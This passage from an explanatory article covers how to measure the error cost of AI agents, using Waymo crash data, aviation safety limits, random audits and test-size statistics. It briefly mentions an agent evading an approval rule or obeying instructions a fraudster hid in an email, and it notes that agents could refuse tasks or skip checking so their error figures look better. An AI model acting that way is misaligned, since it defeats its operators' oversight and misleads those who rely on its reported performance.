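| Tasks per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Missed errors per year | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Loss per task | $10 | $2 | $5 |
| Total loss per year | $100,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |

With more autonomy, the new agent does ten times as many tasks as the old one, so it causes five times as much damage in total even though it does half as much per task. If each task also carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year rises from about 1% to nearly 10%.

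The company may still be right to do this. If each task is worth $100, the extra work is worth up to $9 million, far more than the extra $400,000 in losses. The delegation formula predicts this behavior. Suppose a task is worth $100 and costs $11 to run and check. With a 95% success rate, the company should accept tasks where the average failure costs up to $1,680. With a 99.5% success rate, that limit rises to $17,700. The company therefore uses the improvement to take on more dangerous work, and the expected error cost of the riskiest tasks it accepts rises from $84 to $88.50.

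This reasoning fails when other people bear the losses, and liability alone is a weak remedy for harms too large for the company to pay for. Greater autonomy can also make those harms more likely by connecting an agent to more systems. If Perrow's theory of normal accidents is right, mistakes can then spread in more ways before anyone can intervene.

How strongly people respond to fewer errors is uncertain. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers reacted to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives the equipment saved. Later research on seat belts has mostly found a much smaller response. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom than new users do, which fits the idea that trust grows with use. But people who already wanted to give it more freedom may have been more likely to keep using it.

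Companies can also become more cautious, as they may have done between VentureBeat's July and August surveys. If failures cause this caution, a fall in visible failures could reduce it, even when the risk of a catastrophe has not changed.

If the amount of work and supervision stay the same, fewer costly errors mean less harm, so a hospital that uses an agent only to draft letters should prefer a more reliable one. The safest way to keep that benefit is to base an agent's permissions on the worst it could do with them, and not to expand them just because ordinary mistakes have become rare.

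Measures that limit damage are also more broadly useful than those that make mistakes less frequent. A cap on payments reduces the loss whether an agent misreads an invoice, evades an approval rule or follows instructions a fraudster hid in an email. It doesn't restrain a criminal who runs his own agent, because he decides what that agent may do. The developer's safeguards still matter in that case, and so do the tests used to decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

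## How could error cost be measured in practice?

Regulators, insurers and researchers already judge self-driving cars mainly by how often they crash and how much harm the crashes do. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes enough data for a detailed comparison with human drivers.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own safety research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers at three levels of severity: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer causing injuries (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and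 91% fewer deploying an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The table shows roughly how many crashes those figures imply. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

| Severity | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
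| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%).

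Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a peer-reviewed 2024 study with Waymo that covered 3.8 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and no claims for injuries. A later study by Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures are based on the number of claims, not their dollar amounts, so they do not measure error cost directly.

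### Why is this easier for cars, and what is in dispute?

Miles are a natural measure of how much a car has driven. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes that involve their automated vehicles, and states have long kept police records of crashes by human drivers. Office work done by AI agents has no equivalent unit of measurement, reporting requirement, or record of human errors.

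Even so, the comparisons require many choices. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.49. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

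Waymo's cars and human drivers may also drive in different conditions, which nobody can fully adjust for. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes. They had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much this affected the comparison. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than that average and still be less safe than a careful, sober driver.

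Empty cars are another complication because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They probably explain much less of Waymo's overall advantage, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

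Deaths are too rare to compare yet. In the institute's data, human drivers have about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Small numbers make other results uncertain too. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, while Teoh and colleagues found a 19% higher rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists. The second figure comes from only three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

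Waymo's record also provides little evidence about the safety of other systems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often than those drivers, but its rival Cruise crashed much more often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

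### How does aviation set its targets?

Aircraft regulators set a different limit for each level of severity. These are the usual limits for a large passenger plane:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure applies to each way a plane's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the plane as a whole. Regulators started from the historical record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents were due to failures of the plane's systems. Regulators wanted new planes to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit among them.

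No manufacturer could prove through test flights that a plane will have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because that would take about 3 billion hours without one. Engineers instead calculate the chance from the failure rates of the parts. If a plane crashes only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both systems. Having two similar AI models check each other has the same problem, because both could make the same mistake.

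Aviation regulators generally do not accept an estimated failure rate for software. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing the more harm its failure could do. An AI developer therefore cannot simply borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion figure. It is more useful to set limits by severity, so that a fall in minor failures cannot offset a rise in catastrophic ones.

### What should a company count?

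To calculate an error rate, a company first has to decide what to divide the number of errors by. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) specifies the systems, type of incident, period and unit of exposure (amount of use) in each question. For cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles in a year. A company whose agent pays suppliers could count the agent's wrong payments per 1,000 invoices.

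The unit used to count work matters because an agent can inflate some counts without doing more useful work. If an agent makes 500 errors on 50,000 invoices and takes 30 actions per invoice, it errs on 1% of invoices but on only 0.03% of actions. Adding trivial actions until each invoice took 60 would halve the second figure. The number of finished tasks is harder to inflate. For the worst errors, it may be better to count only the occasions when they could happen, such as each time the agent permanently deletes something.

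Measuring crashes per mile has a similar weakness. Driverless taxis drive many miles without passengers, and a service that adds traffic could cause more crashes in total even if it has fewer per mile. But Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before total injury crashes increased.

Researchers can still compare types of errors when nobody publishes how much a system is used. Only a few operators of driverless cars release their mileage, so Jang examined what kinds of crashes the cars have instead of how often they crash. Human drivers rear-end other cars about as often as they are rear-ended. Driverless cars rear-ended others only about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. A company could likewise compare the share of an agent's mistakes that are wrong payments with the same share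 for its clerks, though this would not show which of them makes more mistakes overall.

### How should it grade the harm?

The next step is to sort errors into severity classes and estimate the average loss in each. An accounts department might call an error minor if it costs less than $100, moderate up to $10,000 and severe above that. Some harm has no obvious price, but governments price even deaths when they decide which safety rules are worthwhile. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at about $13 million. A company that does not want to price a leak of medical records can report the number of leaks separately.

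The classes should depend on the harm, not on how the company responds to it. Crash researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but companies often collect a self-driving car because it can no longer drive itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the self-driving car was usually the one that got hit. Reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones when Jang counted any tow as serious, but none remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

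A company also has to decide which losses are the agent's fault. Waymo's crash figures include every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in only 10 of 64 crashes. If a supplier sends an invoice with the wrong amount and the agent pays it, the agent may have done what a careful clerk would do. The company still needs to know about the loss, but a better agent might not have prevented it.

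### How can it find errors that nobody reported?

Counting reported errors would reward companies whose staff keep quiet, as the research on hospital teams suggests. A better method is to audit a random sample. Suppose a company handles 50,000 invoices in a year, and staff and suppliers report errors in 100 of them. The company then checks 1,000 of the invoices thoroughly, chosen at random, and finds errors in ten, two of which had already been reported. That suggests about 500 invoices contain errors, five times the number reported.

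Auditors also miss errors, and the company can estimate how many by planting 50 known errors in the sample. If the auditors find 40 of them, they catch about 80%, and the estimate rises from 500 errors to 625. The auditors should not know which errors are planted or whether a person or an agent did the work.

If the auditors missed nothing, the ten errors would give these estimates for the year:

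| Severity | Assumed average loss | Errors in sample | Errors per year (95% range) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $20 | 8 | 400 (170 to 790) | $8,000 |
| Moderate | $1,000 | 2 | 100 (12 to 360) | $100,000 |
| Severe | $50,000 | 0 | 0 (up to 150) | $0 (up to $7.5 million) |

The best estimate is $108,000 a year, or about $2 per invoice. But the sample cannot rule out another $7.5 million from severe errors, so publishing only the best estimate would be misleading.

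The company can remove most of this uncertainty cheaply by checking every payment above $10,000. An overpayment can't be larger than the payment itself, so these checks would cover every overpayment that costs more than $10,000. If there are 400 such payments and each costs $10 to check, the total is $4,000. The company should then use the random sample for the remaining payments. This approach would still miss some kinds of severe error, such as an agent sending a supplier's bank details to a fraudster.

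### How many tasks does a test need?

The upper limit for severe errors comes from a simple rule. If an agent makes an error on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

highest plausible error rate = 3 / *n*

After 1,000 tasks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks if there are no errors, 47,000 if there is one, and 63,000 if there are two. If checkers notice only half of all errors, even a run in which they find none has to be twice as long.

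The tasks also have to be varied. Running the same 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 results, but mostly shows that the agent is reliable on those 100 tasks. A new version of the agent may behave differently, so strictly speaking the count should restart after each major update. Waymo, however, combines miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group.

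Most tests of agents are far too small to measure rare failures. According to Liu and Li, dependable estimates of these failures require 10,000 or more runs. Many tests are too small even to show which of two agents succeeds more often. For example, in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) gave two agents the same 100 tasks. One completed 31 and the other 25, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points.

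When losses are rare and large, the average loss in a small test is almost certain to be wrong. Consider an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss on each task, for an expected loss of $100 per task. About 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 tasks will show no losses, for an average of $0. If one loss occurs, the average will be $1,000 per task, ten times too high.

Mild errors happen more often than severe ones, so they can provide evidence sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) divides crashes into four severity classes. Waymo had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the two mildest classes but not in the two most severe. A fall in mild errors is weak evidence of a fall in severe ones unless both have the same causes.

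### How often do people make the same mistakes?

An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong may be an improvement or a liability, depending on how often the clerks get them wrong. For most office work, nobody has records of human error as good as those for driving.

The available figures suggest that people make many mistakes. A 2013 review by Keers and colleagues combined studies in which observers watched hospital staff give patients drugs. The median error rate was about 8% of doses, or about 20% including doses given at the wrong time. Ray Panko's reviews of audits found mistakes in most of the working spreadsheets examined. METR's human participants, as described earlier, also failed many of the longer software tasks.

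None of these figures is a good baseline for a particular company. The drug figure more than doubles when the definition changes, and most of the errors it counts do little harm. Recorded rates can also vary widely between workplaces, as they did in Edmondson's hospital units. To find out whether an agent is better than its clerks, a company should therefore audit both on the same kinds of invoices.

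Comparing the agent's error rate with the clerks' takes a larger sample than one might expect. If auditors find errors on 10 of the agent's 1,000 invoices and 20 of the clerks' 1,000, the agent appears to make half as many errors, but the 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from about zero to two percentage points. The company should also compare what the errors cost.

### How could companies game the measure?

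Once a company's sales or insurance premiums depend on its error cost, it will have reasons to make the figure look better than it is. The simplest way is to give its agent easy work. Waymo's method suggests a remedy, because it adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive. Similarly, a tester can measure each agent's error rates on easy and hard tasks separately, then combine them using the same mix for every agent. Suppose agent A errs on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and agent B on 0.8% and 8%. B is better on both, but if 90% of A's tasks are easy and only half of B's are, A's overall error rate is 1.9% and B's is 4.4%. With an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, A's rate is 5.5% and B's is still 4.4%.

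Refusing tasks can produce the same effect, so a company should publish how many tasks its agent declined and what happened to them afterward. An agent can also seem efficient because it uses few resources on tasks it fails. In a smaller set of 23 tasks, Salman and colleagues found 18 on which one agent did at least as well as the other while using less time and memory, but both agents failed on ten of those 18.

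A company can also shift the cost to someone else. If an agent does less checking and its users do more, the agent becomes cheaper to run and perhaps stays as accurate, but the total cost may rise. Liu and Li note that existing tests do not track whether such savings shift costs to reviewers. Recording people's time alongside the agent's running cost would reveal this shift.

Failing to report errors is harder to prevent. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could find out because there were witnesses and video, but an error in a company's private records may leave no evidence outside the company. Random audits by an independent firm would help, as would making the penalty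 for hiding an error much larger than the penalty for reporting one. Insurance claims are another check, because people who suffer a loss have a reason to file them.

### Recent proposals for scores and incident reports

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would adjust an agent's score for risk. One approach is to subtract the expected loss from the value of the completed work, as the delegation formula does. Another is to set a limit on catastrophic failures, so that no amount of other success can make up for exceeding it. Liu and Li describe a method, CCPO, for minimizing the cost of running an agent while keeping its reliability above one threshold and its rate of catastrophic failure below another.

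A hypothetical company might require a success rate of at least 90% and no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks. It has three options:

| Option | Success rate | Catastrophes | Running cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1 in 1,000 | $4 |
| B | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | $6 |
| C | 88% | 1 in 100,000 | $3 |

The company should choose B. A has the highest success rate but exceeds the limit on catastrophes, and C succeeds too rarely. Using a limit means nobody has to calculate exactly what a catastrophe would cost, but someone still has to estimate how often catastrophes occur. Verifying even the one-in-10,000 limit takes about 30,000 tasks without a catastrophe. For most agents, the company would have to rely partly on evidence about safeguards, such as whether the agent has permission to delete the database.

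Incident reports could eventually supply better data on rare losses because they cover many companies. But the reports can be hard to use, as they have been for self-driving cars. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records, because companies had filed updates and duplicates. They judged that 78% of the 736 crashes they kept were too minor for an ordinary driver to report. In June 2025, the regulator raised the reporting threshold, which should make the data easier to use but will also leave out more near misses.

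Companies also filled in the forms differently. Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so selecting only crashes with "none" in that field would return almost nothing but Waymo's. The written descriptions often omitted important facts. Jang had an AI model classify crashes from these descriptions and compared the results with the forms' fixed fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies worded the descriptions.

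A reporting system for AI agents could avoid some of these problems by requiring one record per incident, with fixed fields for the loss, the agent's permissions, whether anyone had approved the action and how long the error went unnoticed. It should also require each company to report how many tasks its agents attempted. Teoh and colleagues want a similar rule for self-driving cars that would require every operator to report its mileage by month and location. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage data.
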